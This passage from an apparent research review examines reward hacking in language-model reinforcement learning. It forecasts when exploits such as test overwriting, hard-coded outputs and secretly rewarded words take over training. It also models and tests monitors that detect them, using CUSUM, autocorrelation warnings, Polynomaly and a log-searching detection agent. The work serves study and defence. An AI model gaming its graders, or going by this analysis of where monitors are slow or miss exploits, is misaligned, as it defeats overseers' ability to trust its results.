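Starting with the easy tasks also made the exploit dominate earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard tasks together at the end, where few correct answers compete with an exploit. Their result is compatible with the delay that Wong, Engels and Nanda found on easier problems, because an easy-first order only postpones the hard tasks that an easier dataset would replace.

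The learning rate also had a large effect on when the exploit took over. When Deng and colleagues lowered it from 0.00007 to 0.00003, all ten runs of the larger model appear to have the same recorded takeover step, most likely because the exploit did not become dominant in any of them before training ended. A lower rate also slows honest learning, so delaying the exploit by some number of steps is not necessarily an improvement.

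### How SimHack simulates a run

Running every candidate recipe several times would take a lot of compute. Deng and colleagues therefore built SimHack, a simulator that forecasts the distribution of dates an exploit might take over, before anyone trains with the recipe. For each task, SimHack tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else, without modeling the neural network. The researchers estimate the initial probabilities by sampling answers from the starting model.

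At each simulated step, SimHack takes the tasks the recipe schedules and randomly draws a number of answers of each kind according to the current probabilities. It then calculates each answer's advantage within its group, as GRPO does, and uses the results to update the probabilities for every task. The update includes tasks outside the batch because a model that learns to cheat on one problem may start cheating on others.

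The updates work on odds. For each task, SimHack records how far training has moved the logarithm of the odds of an exploit, compared with an answer of the third kind, from its starting value. This offset, Δ, begins at zero, and without some smoothing over successive steps the update is

Δ_new = (1 + η·A)·Δ + η·b,

where η adjusts for the learning rate. The multiplicative term A strengthens or weakens a change that has already happened, while the additive term b can start one where Δ is still zero. Correct answers have an offset of their own, which follows the same rule.

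SimHack calculates A and b from the sampled answers, using two sets of learned numbers. One set describes how strongly an outcome on a task affects other tasks, and the other describes how strongly each task responds. The researchers fit these numbers to real reference runs by choosing the values that make the behaviour observed at each step most probable.

### One update by hand

In an invented example, the starting model answers a hard task correctly 2% of the time, exploits the flaw 1% of the time and fails the other 97%. Earlier steps have raised the exploit's offset to 1.0 and left the offset for correct answers at zero. This multiplies the odds of an exploit against a failure by e (about 2.7) and raises the probability of an exploit to about 2.7%.

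SimHack draws 16 answers and gets one exploit and 15 failures. The exploit earns 3.5 points and each failure earns 0.5 for code that compiles, so the mean is 0.69, the standard deviation is 0.73 and the exploit's advantage is about 3.9. Suppose that the learned numbers turn the batch into A = 0.1 and b = 0.8 for this task, with η = 1. The new offset is

1.1 × 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.9.

The odds of an exploit relative to a failure are now e^1.9, or 6.7, times their starting value of 0.01/0.97, which gives 0.069. The odds of a correct answer remain 0.02/0.97, or 0.021, and a failure counts as 1. The probability of an exploit is therefore 0.069/(0.069 + 0.021 + 1), or about 6.3%.

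A single lucky draw more than doubled the rate. There was also a 47% chance that all 16 answers would fail, in which case every advantage would have been zero and the task would have contributed nothing to the update.

A second task has the same starting probabilities, an offset of zero and no answers in the batch. If the first task's exploit gives the second task b = 0.2, the second task's exploit rate rises from 1% to 1.2%. The multiplicative term has no effect because the offset it multiplies is zero. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives 100 possible dates for when the exploit takes over under this recipe.

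### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same random task order. They then forecast when an exploit would become dominant in the larger model under eight recipes. They had also run each recipe ten times, and they repeatedly split those ten runs into two groups of five, using the first group as the outcome to predict and the median of the second as a rival forecast.

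| Recipe for the larger model | SimHack's error in the median date | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Exploit-prone tasks first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Exploit-prone tasks last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy tasks first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per task | 19.3% | 40.3% |
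| 64 rollouts per task | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The right-hand column shows how much repeated runs vary. Two groups of five runs with identical settings had median dates that differed by 23.5% on average, even though taking medians smooths out some chance variation. Leaving out the lower learning rate, where nothing varied, raises the average to 26.9%. If the dates followed a normal distribution, a 26.9% average difference would imply a standard deviation for single runs of roughly 45% of the median. With a median of step 100, about a third of runs would reach dominance before step 55 or after step 145.

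Deng and colleagues treat each task order as a separate recipe, so their runs of the same recipe differ mainly in the answers the model happened to sample. In Wong, Engels and Nanda's experiments, the seed also shuffles the tasks, so differences between runs include any effect of task order.

SimHack's 11.3% error is impressive but probably partly lucky, because even a forecaster who knew every recipe's true median would be wrong by roughly 17% on average. That knowledge would remove the chance error from one group of five runs but not the other. SimHack also ranked the recipes better than the real runs did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 with the observed medians, compared with 0.67, though this rests on only eight recipes.

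The forecasts of early takeovers were less convincing. A developer deciding when to stop a run may care more about the 20th percentile, the date by which a fifth of runs have reached dominance. Deng and colleagues scored these forecasts with a loss that penalises a late forecast four times as heavily as an early one. SimHack's average loss was 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for the five real runs. Its lead came entirely from the recipe that put exploit-prone tasks last. Across the other six recipes whose dates varied, the real runs did better, with a loss of 6.4% against SimHack's 8.0%.

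### Choosing the order of tasks

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to look for safer task orders. They simulated several orders designed by hand to delay exploitation, picked the four with the best forecasts, and trained real models with them. On average, the exploit took 96.6% longer to reach dominance in these models than in models trained with four ordinary orders. The models trained with the selected orders also solved slightly more problems honestly before that point, a relative gain of 4.7%.

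Nearly doubling the time available for honest training would be valuable, but the comparison somewhat favors the method because the ordinary orders included easy-first and exploit-prone-first, which a careful developer might already avoid. The researchers also did not train with designs that SimHack ranked poorly, so the gain could come as much from the human designs as from the simulator's choice among them. The forecast and real dates across all eight orders had a rank correlation of 0.79, which supports the simulator, though part of that correlation comes from the difference between the two groups of four.

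SimHack can also rank tasks by how strongly an exploit on each one spreads to others. In the hard-coding environment, the answer to the top-ranked problem listed a few known outputs and returned zero for everything else. The answer to the third-ranked problem reversed and joined some strings, which could be a mistake rather than an exploit. Removing the highest-ranked tasks and training again would show whether they help the exploit spread.

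### What a forecast requires

SimHack's ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at 49 GPU-hours each. The 133 GPU-hours leave out the sampling needed to estimate the starting probabilities. For the test-overwriting environment, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or slightly more than a million. The larger model produces about that many in 20 average runs with 256 answers per step. Sampling takes less compute than training, and one set of samples can be used for many recipes, so SimHack saves the most compute for a developer who wants to screen dozens of recipes.

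Even a million samples may miss an exploit. If none of the 1,024 answers sampled for a task uses it, SimHack substitutes a small positive probability for zero, so the forecast depends partly on the value chosen.

SimHack also needs reference runs on the same tasks, because the values it learns are specific to individual problems. Those runs must contain the exploit, and a detector must recognise it, so SimHack cannot forecast a strategy that nobody has seen, such as box surfing before the first seeker tried it. The test went from a model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 4 billion, and a much larger model might find exploits that a small one cannot produce.

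### Starting rates and task difficulty

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a company's own small experiments, published alongside an offer of free training for outside researchers. The company trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters for 100 steps, with 128 answers per step, and secretly rewarded one word. The total reward was

(1 − w)·visible + w·hidden,

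where the visible part scored the requested task, the hidden part recorded whether the word appeared, and w set the balance between them. In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the company changed the rewarded word.

| Rewarded word | Share of answers before training | Steps until half the answers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
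| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The order matches what one would expect if a higher starting rate leads to earlier dominance. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by the last step and was still rising. But the lowest rates are very uncertain. All six are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the company sampled 640 answers and saw "Tuesday" once. One case in 640 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.004% and 0.9%.

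Prime Intellect writes that the relationship flattens below 1%, but its figures suggest that it steepens. Each doubling of the starting rate saved about 15 steps between 0.47% and 1.56%, compared with about 3 between 1.56% and 7.81%.

The company also concludes that no exploit is too rare for training to amplify, but its experiment is only a limited test of that claim. At a rate of 0.16%, the word would appear about once every five steps, so training had a regular supply of examples. An exploit that occurs once in a million answers might never appear in a run of this length, which has only 12,800 answers.

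In a second set of experiments, the rewarded word was "silver", and the company changed how it scored a writing task with checks such as "exactly five sentences" and "no commas".

| Scoring of the visible task | Visible reward | Steps until half the answers used the word |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
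| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The exploit took over sooner when the task was either hopeless or already solved. In both cases the visible reward is nearly the same for every answer, so the hidden word accounts for almost all the differences in reward within a group. If the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, even a small bonus then produces a full-sized advantage. When the model can improve honestly, better answers also earn more, so the word accounts for less of the difference in reward.

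This explanation fits the result of Wong, Engels and Nanda, whose easier problems were still far from solved. However, Prime Intellect doesn't mention repeating its runs. If their timing varied as much as in the runs of Deng and colleagues, chance alone could produce a range from 38 to 77 steps. Another run, apparently with the same settings as the 58-step run, took 64 steps. This suggests less variation, but one pair of runs is weak evidence.

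The company's experiments with instructions have the same problem. Telling the models not to write about metals moved the takeover from step 64 to step 41 in the 1-billion-parameter model, and from step 66 to step 53 in a 3-billion-parameter model. Telling them that they could optimise for any scoring pattern moved it to step 51 in the smaller model, but the larger one did not exploit the reward within 100 steps. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether the two models really respond differently.

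### Qwen models that learned slowly

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports very different results with Qwen3 models. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and trained mainly the versions with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In the run EleutherAI shows, the gap between the flawed reward and the secure one grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Even that gap overstated the cheating, because many of the supposed exploits were genuine attempts at a solution with bugs that the flawed tests missed.

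EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models do not readily carry a tendency to cheat from one problem to another. It fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to cheat, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen3 fewer than 5%. *Countdown-Code* also found that Qwen3 models were slower to start cheating than other models, even after fine-tuning on examples of cheating.

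The model family cannot be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-4B overwrote its tests in all ten runs on the standard problems. The number of different flaws may matter more. The same trick works on all 992 of those problems, so a success on one helps with all the others. EleutherAI's 26 types of flaw are spread over about 750 problems, so each trick would work on only about 29 if the types were equally common. EleutherAI could test this explanation by training on one type at a time. Its runs are also censored, so they show that exploitation was slow under those conditions but not what would have happened with longer training.

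### Does the starting rate predict the date?

Deng and colleagues cite Prime Intellect's experiments for the view that an exploit becomes dominant sooner when its starting rate is higher, but they did not reliably find this in their own experiments. Cheating took substantially longer to become dominant in some policies that cheated more before training, while some that rarely cheated changed quickly.

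The two findings are easier to reconcile given that the studies varied different things. Prime Intellect changed the word but kept the model and task the same. For each model, *Countdown-Code* likewise changed only the share of cheating examples, and exploitation again began later with the smallest share. Lyu and colleagues' results on exposure are consistent with this. Deng and colleagues compared starting policies and recipes, which can also differ in how often they solve the tasks and how quickly behaviour spreads between tasks. Those differences can outweigh the effect of the starting rate.

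An average exploit rate also doesn't show which tasks the exploits occur on. Suppose two models each cheat on 1% of answers, the first mostly on tasks where half its answers succeed and the second mostly on tasks where nearly all fail. With 16 answers per task, GRPO would give an exploit that is the only success among the 16 about four times the advantage of a successful exploit on a task where half the answers succeed. Exploits would therefore probably become dominant sooner in the second model.

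SimHack starts from the exploit rate on each task, so its success is evidence that starting rates are informative when combined with the rest of the training recipe. A developer who measures only the average exploit rate before training can compare similar runs of the same model, but has little basis for predicting when an exploit will take over under a different recipe.

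## Mathematical models of a rare strategy's growth and detection

SimHack tracks each task separately and uses parameters fitted to real runs. A much simpler model, with two strategies and a fixed difference in reward, explains why an exploit can stay rare for most of a run and then spread within a few steps. It also shows how much lead time remains when a monitor catches the exploit at a given rate.

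### Three growth equations

Let p be the share of episodes that use the better strategy, and D the extra reward it earns over the other one. The policy has a score, called a logit, for each strategy, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With two strategies, only the difference z between the scores matters:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Under plain policy gradient, each score changes at a rate equal to the strategy's share times its advantage over the average reward. The better strategy has a share of p and an advantage of D(1 − p), so its score rises at the rate D·p(1 − p). The other strategy's score falls at the same rate, so z grows at 2D·p(1 − p). A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

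dp/dt = 2D·p²(1 − p)².

In this equation, a rare strategy grows slowly for two reasons. The policy seldom tries it, and a given change in the strategy's score has little effect on its probability when that probability is small. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives the same squared terms for a simple choice between two actions.

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the two strategies are the only source of variation, that standard deviation is D·√(p(1 − p)), and the equation becomes

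dp/dt = 2·[p(1 − p)]^1.5.

D cancels out, so a strategy that earns slightly more reward spreads as fast as one that earns much more. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this equation for GRPO with a perfectly reliable grader and solves it exactly.

The third equation comes from evolutionary game theory, where it describes how a fitter type spreads through a population:

dp/dt = D·p(1 − p).

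This is the replicator equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that the scores under plain policy gradient follow a very similar but not identical rule. Natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities, does produce the replicator equation.

### From one episode in 10,000 to half of them

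Suppose the better strategy starts at 0.01% of episodes and takes 1,000 steps to reach 50% under each rule. The last three columns show the lead time if an alarm sounds when the strategy reaches the stated rate.

| Update rule | Time spent below 0.1% | Alarm at 0.1% | Alarm at 1% | Alarm at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 90% | 101 steps | 11 steps | 1 step |
| GRPO with very large groups | 68% | 316 steps | 99 steps | 27 steps |
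| Replicator equation | 25% | 750 steps | 499 steps | 239 steps |

The differences come from how long the share takes to double while it is small. Under the replicator equation, every doubling takes the same time. Under plain policy gradient, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the first few take most of the run. GRPO with large groups falls in between, with each doubling taking about 71% as long as the last. An alarm set at a 1% share therefore leaves about half of the total time under the replicator equation and about 1% of it under plain policy gradient.

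The same arithmetic shows why a few examples of cheating before reinforcement learning can matter so much, as they did in *Countdown-Code*. Under plain policy gradient, raising a strategy's starting share from 0.01% to 1% shortens the wait by 99%. Rad and colleagues note that a strategy with a share of exactly zero never grows, because training has nothing to reinforce.

### What small groups change

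The GRPO equation assumes that every group of answers is large enough to contain the rare strategy in its true proportion. At a rate of 0.1%, a group of 16 answers contains the strategy only 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 about 6% of the time. The other groups provide no information about it.

Small groups also limit how strongly GRPO can reinforce a rare success. At a rate of 0.1%, the equation uses a standard deviation of about 0.03, which gives an advantage of about 32. In a real group, a lone success has an advantage of only 3.9 among 16 answers or 7.9 among 64, as calculated earlier, however rare the strategy is overall. Averaged over all possible groups, the push towards the strategy is about an eighth of the equation's value for groups of 16, and a quarter for groups of 64.

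While the strategy averages far fewer than one success per group, its expected growth is proportional to p², as under plain policy gradient. The share of time spent below 0.1% rises from 68% to about 90% with groups of 16 and 89% with groups of 64. The first row of the table is therefore a better guide to GRPO than the second for the group sizes used in language-model studies.

Chance also makes individual runs depart from these averages. Rad and colleagues compare the effect to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The typical fluctuation is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so it is half as large with groups of 64 as with groups of 16.

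### Disagreement about the exponent

The analysis of GRPO in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) leads to a very different curve. It assumes that each update moves directly to the best new probabilities, subject to a penalty for moving far from the old ones. Growth is then proportional to p(1 − p) with plain weighting and to √(p(1 − p)) with GRPO. Under GRPO, the strategy would spend only about 3% of the time with p below 0.1%.

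Heckel and colleagues recognise that this clock ignores the number of attempts needed to find a success, so they also measure time by weighting each moment at share p by 1/p. On that clock, GRPO's growth is proportional to p^1.5·√(1 − p), and p is below 0.1% for 69% of the time, almost the same as in Rad and colleagues' equation.

Data from Prime Intellect's experiments with secretly rewarded words allow a rough check of the equations. The table below scales each equation to match the 18 steps that "Midnight" took to appear in half of the answers.

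| Word | Starting rate | Observed steps | Plain gradient | GRPO, large groups | Replicator | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 | 165 | 58 | 28 | 20 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 83 | 41 | 25 | 20 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 56 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 14 |

None of the equations fits every word. The large-group GRPO equation comes closest for "Copper" and the replicator equation for "Forgotten", while the square-root equation predicts far too little difference between the rare words and the common ones. "Tuesday" is hard to interpret because its starting rate is so uncertain. A true rate of 0.05% would raise the large-group GRPO prediction to about 103 steps. With one run per word, these data are stronger evidence against a nearly flat relationship than for any one of the other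 three equations over the rest.

### More than two strategies

A third strategy can delay the best one far beyond what the two-strategy equations predict. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) simulates a choice between three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy started with 5% on the best action, 1% on the second-best and 94% on the worst, it was close to optimal after 100 updates. When it started with 1% on the best action and 5% on the second-best, it moved to the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it.

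The three actions can represent an exploit, a good honest solution and a failure. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) explains why the honest solution stays dominant for so long. Failures pull the average reward below 0.9, which gives the honest solution a positive advantage, and because it is common, its score rises quickly. In this example, once the honest solution is dominant, its score rises faster than the exploit's until the exploit is at least four times as common as the failures. A developer would see a long period of stable, honest behaviour, even though the exploit earned more reward throughout.

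The 2023 survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* describes even worse cases, in which plain softmax policy gradient needs exponentially many updates to make substantial progress because the best action's probability is close to zero.

Mei and Osband propose giving more weight to actions that are both successful and unlikely. In the same example, their method left the second-best action much sooner. An exploit is also a successful and unlikely action, so the method could shorten a monitor's lead time, though they did not test this.

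Many exploits earn the same reward as an honest solution, so D is zero between them. Rad and colleagues found that GRPO then favours whichever successful strategy is already more common, whereas the replicator equation would keep the ratio between the two constant. If 90% of the successful answers to a task are honest and 10% use an exploit, the exploit's share of the successes shrinks as training reduces the failures. If the exploit starts with 90%, it drives out the honest solution. This helps to explain why the exploits that Lyu and colleagues studied emerged on hard problems, where honest successes were scarce.

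Rad and colleagues also conclude that grading errors only slow learning if the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Their model assumes the grader accepts every kind of wrong answer at the same rate. A grader that rejects most wrong answers but always accepts one trick would meet their condition on average and still fully reward that trick.

### Changing opponents and shared parameters

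In self-play, D can change sign during a run. Climbing a ramp wastes the seekers' time until the hiders build forts, so training may make the behaviour rarer before it becomes useful. Under plain policy gradient, halving the share that remains at that point roughly doubles the time the behaviour then takes to become common.

In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) used a simple game to show that plain policy gradient is slow to adopt an action it rarely chooses. The learner wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent, which plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switches, the learner rarely chooses tails, so it adapts slowly. Hennes and colleagues then added a third action that always loses. With plain policy gradient, the total reward the learner missed, compared with always choosing tails,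 grew in proportion to the length of the game, but it stayed roughly constant with a method closely related to the replicator equation.

The equations also treat each task as if it had its own scores, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Schaul and colleagues analysed two tasks that share one parameter and need opposite values of it. If J₁ and J₂ are the success rates on the two tasks, the first changes at the rate

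2·J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)·J₂(1 − J₂).

The second term is the interference. With success rates of 1% and 10%, it is more than four times as large as the first, so the rarer skill declines while the other improves. The rarer skill starts to recover only when the other is almost fully learned. In simulations with up to eight tasks, most learning curves looked like staircases, and each plateau took exponentially longer to overcome than the last.

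The long pause before box surfing looks similar, but Baker and colleagues did not test whether interference caused it. Shared parameters can instead help a strategy spread between tasks, as is assumed in SimHack. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, a 2026 analysis of GRPO and two related methods, concludes that a strategy's growth on one problem depends on the answers to all the training problems.

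A strategy may also stop growing before it dominates. Some versions of GRPO penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that with this penalty the success rate settles above the reference model's. This rate may be below 100%, so an exploit could remain at a moderate rate indefinitely.

### How many episodes to review

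Growth equations describe when an exploit becomes common, but a monitor has to find it in a sample. If an exploit occurs in a share p of episodes, the chance of seeing at least one case in n randomly chosen episodes is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an exploit appears in 0.1% of episodes, reviewers who recognise every case need to read about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. If they recognise only 70% of the cases they read, they need about 4,300. If reviewers who recognise every case find no exploit in 3,000 episodes, they can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 0.1%.

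A team that reviews 100 episodes per step needs 30 steps to review 3,000. In the earlier example, when the strategy's rate is 0.1%, those 30 steps would take up almost a third of the time left under plain policy gradient, but only 4% under the replicator equation.

Reviewing only rewarded answers can reduce the work of finding an exploit. Suppose that 5% of answers earn the reward and that every exploit is among them. An exploit in 0.1% of all answers then makes up 2% of the rewarded ones, and reviewing about 150 of those gives a 95% chance of finding it. This advantage shrinks as the model improves, because legitimate successes make up more of the rewarded answers.

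When a strategy is rare, false positives can outnumber real cases. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of honest episodes, a sample of 3,000 episodes with three real cases will also produce about 30 false ones. Someone then has to examine every flagged episode before the team can draw conclusions.

### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

Judging each step's sample alone wastes information, because several slightly unusual steps in a row can be convincing together. CUSUM ("cumulative sum") is a standard test for detecting a change in a stream of measurements. The user specifies a normal rate and a worrying rate. Each new sample raises a running total if it fits the worrying rate better and lowers it if it fits the normal rate better. The total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period cannot cancel out later evidence.

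Suppose the normal exploit rate is 0.1%, the worrying rate is 1%, and the team reviews 100 episodes per step. If k of them use the exploit, the evidence from that step is

k·ln(0.01/0.001) + (100 − k)·ln(0.99/0.999),

which is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at 1% than at 0.1%. A step without exploits contributes −0.90, one exploit gives +1.41, and two give +3.72. The average is −0.67 per step while the rate is 0.1% and +1.41 after it rises to 1%.

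If the rate has just risen and the next five steps contain 1, 0, 2, 1 and 2 exploits, the total starts at zero and goes to 1.4, 0.5, 4.2, 5.6 and 9.3. With an alarm level of 7, the alarm sounds at the fifth step, which is about the average delay.

A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but slower detection. If the test's assumptions hold, the average time between false alarms is at least e^h steps for an alarm level of h.

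| Alarm level | Average steps between false alarms, at least | Approximate delay after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 3.6 steps |
| 7 | 1,097 | 5 steps |
| 10 | 22,026 | 7.1 steps |

Accepting a longer delay is worthwhile because each additional step multiplies the guaranteed time between false alarms by about four. An alarm that sounds whenever a single step contains at least three exploits would give a false alarm about once in 6,600 steps and take nearly 13 steps to detect the rise. CUSUM can guarantee a similar false-alarm rate with a delay of six or seven steps.

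The example favours CUSUM because the rate jumps from 0.1% to 1% at once. If the rate rises gradually, the average evidence stays negative until the rate passes 0.39%. In the 1,000-step example, the strategy goes from that point to dominance in only 27 steps under plain policy gradient, compared with about 600 under the replicator equation. A lower worrying rate makes the test sensitive earlier, but each step then provides less evidence.

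Detector errors also slow the test. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest episodes, the flagged share rises only from about 1.1% to 2% when the exploit rate goes from 0.1% to 1%. The average evidence falls to 0.29 per step, so the test takes about 24 steps instead of five to reach an alarm level of 7.

### Rising autocorrelation as a warning

Some systems recover from small disturbances more and more slowly as they approach a tipping point. Successive measurements then become more alike, so the correlation between them, called autocorrelation, rises towards 1. Ecologists and climate scientists use this rise as an early warning of abrupt change.

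Chauhan (2025), in *Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming*, proposes applying it to exploits. The method removes the trend from the exploit rate, calculates the autocorrelation in a moving window, and gives a warning when the autocorrelation exceeds 0.7. Chauhan reports that warnings came 700 to 2,800 steps before onset, with no false alarms.

This is an informal claim in a blog post, and nobody seems to have published a rigorous test of it. Chauhan's tables cover four training methods at five levels of difficulty, with eight onsets among the 20 combinations. The reported detection rates imply that the method gave warnings for six of the eight. Six correct warnings out of six would be compatible with a true precision as low as 61%, even if the warnings were independent. The onsets fall between steps 1,100 and 8,000, but the only run that Chauhan describes as real training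 in that part of the work lasted 50 steps. The post also gives no threshold for onset, so the exploit may already have been spreading when the warnings came.

The theory fits the growth equations only in certain cases. In the replicator equation, small outbreaks of an exploit die away if D is negative, and do so more slowly as D approaches zero. Autocorrelation could therefore rise before something, such as a change in an opponent, makes the exploit profitable. If the exploit earns more from the start, it grows from the start, however slowly, so there is no recovery to slow down.

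Autocorrelation could also rise because the exploit has become easier to measure. While the exploit is very rare, most of the variation between steps is sampling noise, which is independent from one step to the next. Once the true rate starts to climb, successive values become similar unless the calculation removes the whole trend. The rise in autocorrelation would then reflect growth that CUSUM could detect from the same counts.

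A proper test could plant flaws and repeat each training recipe at least ten times, with control runs that have no flaw. The researchers would choose the window, the threshold and the method of removing the trend before seeing the results, and compare the warnings with those from CUSUM at the same false-alarm rate. The controls matter because chance can push the estimated autocorrelation over the threshold. With 50 measurements in a window and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the estimate would exceed 0.7 about one time in twenty, and a long run contains many windows.

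## Tests of monitors that read training episodes

CUSUM needs a count of exploits, so a person or program has to recognise exploits in the episodes. Several groups have built monitors that recognise them from what the agent does or writes. These monitors differ in what they need beforehand, and most of their tests do not measure how early in a run the monitor would raise an alarm.

### Comparing a suspect policy with a trusted one

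In 2022, Pan and colleagues published Polynomaly, an early benchmark for such monitors, along with their nine flawed rewards. The detector receives a suspect policy and a trusted policy that people have checked and found acceptable. It must classify the suspect policy as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward, and the benchmark leaves out the ambiguous ones.

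The detectors run the suspect policy in the simulation. At regular intervals, they compare the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action in the current situation. They measure the difference with the Hellinger distance, which the Capture the Flag study also used, or with the similar Jensen–Shannon divergence. The anomaly score is either the mean or the range of these differences over the episode.

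The table gives each detector's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the junction | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
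| Merging traffic, average speed | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The range worked best in the epidemic simulation, perhaps because agents that impose restrictions early differ sharply from the trusted policy on a few days and hardly at all on the others. But a developer would need labelled examples to choose a detector, and the tests used few policies. The 88.1% means the detector ranked 37 of 42 pairs of policies correctly.

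Pan and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) with recall (the share of problematic policies that the detector flags). They used the threshold that gave each detector its best F1, which makes some results look better than they are. All three detectors reached 0.824 on the first task, but flagging all ten policies would give the same score.

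Polynomaly's suspect policies differ in network size, so it cannot show when a detector would raise an alarm during training. A developer could use an early checkpoint as the trusted policy and compare later ones with it. But honest learning also changes a policy, so its distance from the early checkpoint would grow even in a run without an exploit.

### An agent that searches the training log

The CHERRL runs of Wang and colleagues have reference onset dates, so researchers can use them to test how well a monitor dates an exploit. The group built a Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a language model with tools for searching a training log. For each answer, the log includes the training step, the prompt, the answer, the score under the flawed reward, and the grading criteria. It omits the clean score and the bonus, and the agent is not told which feature earns the bonus.

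The agent compares answers from early and late checkpoints and proposes a feature that might be raising the scores. It then counts that feature at several steps, narrows down when it spreads, and reports a date with the supporting evidence. If no hypothesis passes these checks, it ends without an alert. In one search, the agent found that late health answers often used the phrase "feel free" to invite more questions. It counted the phrase across checkpoints and put the onset at step 91, the same as the reference date.

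Wang and colleagues compared two versions of this agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which could inspect the same log and write its own scripts. They also tested two fixed chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning as well as its answer. These monitors judged three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, without tools or memory of earlier steps. One also received the scores.

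The table shows how many steps late (+) or early (−) each detector's date was.

| Detector | Self-praise, instructions | Words, instructions | Phrases, health | Tone, health | Layout, instructions | Self-praise, health | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | +4 | +16 | −5 | +7 | +82 | −6 | 120 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | +11 | +41 | −15 | +15 | +84 | −1 | 167 |
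| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | +12 | +104 | +5 | +23 | +40 | +14 | 198 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | −15 | +102 | +2 | 0 | +136 | −14 | 269 |
| Claude Code, Opus | −8 | +35 | +19 | +22 | −180 | −10 | 274 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | +12 | +34 | +9 | +33 | +30 | −302 | 420 |
| Fixed monitor | −146 | +53 | Missed | Missed | −18 | Missed | 217 (three runs) |
| Fixed monitor with scores | −188 | +74 | Missed | Missed | −38 | Missed | 300 (three runs) |

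The best agent's total error is 120 steps, of which 82 come from the three-part layout, whose onset depends heavily on the thresholds. If any date within the range of possible onsets counts as correct, the best agent's total error falls to 11 steps, compared with 80 for the best coding agent.

The best detection agent and the best coding agent both used Qwen3.5-plus, so the detection agent's advantage should come from its tools and search procedure. But that advantage depends heavily on the run on favoured words. Without that run, the coding agent's total would be 94 steps and the detection agent's 104.

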